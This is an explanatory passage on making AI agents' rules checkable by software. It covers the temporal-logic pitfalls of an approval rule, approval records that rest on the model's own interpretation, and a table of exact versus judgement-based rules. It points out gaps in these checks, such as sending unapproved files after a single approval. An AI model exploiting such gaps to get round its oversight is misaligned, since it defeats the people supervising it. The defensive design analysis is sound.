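"Never send a file before approval" is an exact rule if both events appear in the log. In temporal logic it becomes "(not send until approve) or always not send". But this formula allows the agent to send any number of files after one approval, including files that nobody approved. To prevent this, the designer has to require that each file sent has an earlier approval with the same file identifier.

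The approval must also be reliable. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, a tool called "action_confirmed" recorded the customer's approval and did nothing else. Software can check exactly whether that call came before a refund, but the record is accurate only if the model correctly understood from the conversation that the customer agreed. A button that only the customer can press would let software check the approval exactly too.

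| Rule | What decides whether the agent obeyed it | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a file before a person approves that file | Button presses and file identifiers in the log | Yes |
| Never refund more than $42 at once | The amount in the tool call | Yes |
| Identify the customer before opening their order | The order of the calls and the database entry | Yes, if the database is correct |
| Change a booking only after the customer agrees in the chat | The model's interpretation of the reply | No |
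| Never send confidential information | A classifier's or a person's judgement of the content | No |
| Never deceive the customer | A judgement about beliefs and meaning | No |

A designer can sometimes replace a rule that requires judgement with an exact one. For example, "never send confidential information" could become "never send a file from the legal department's folder". Software can enforce the second rule without error, but the rule will block harmless files in that folder and allow confidential ones stored elsewhere.
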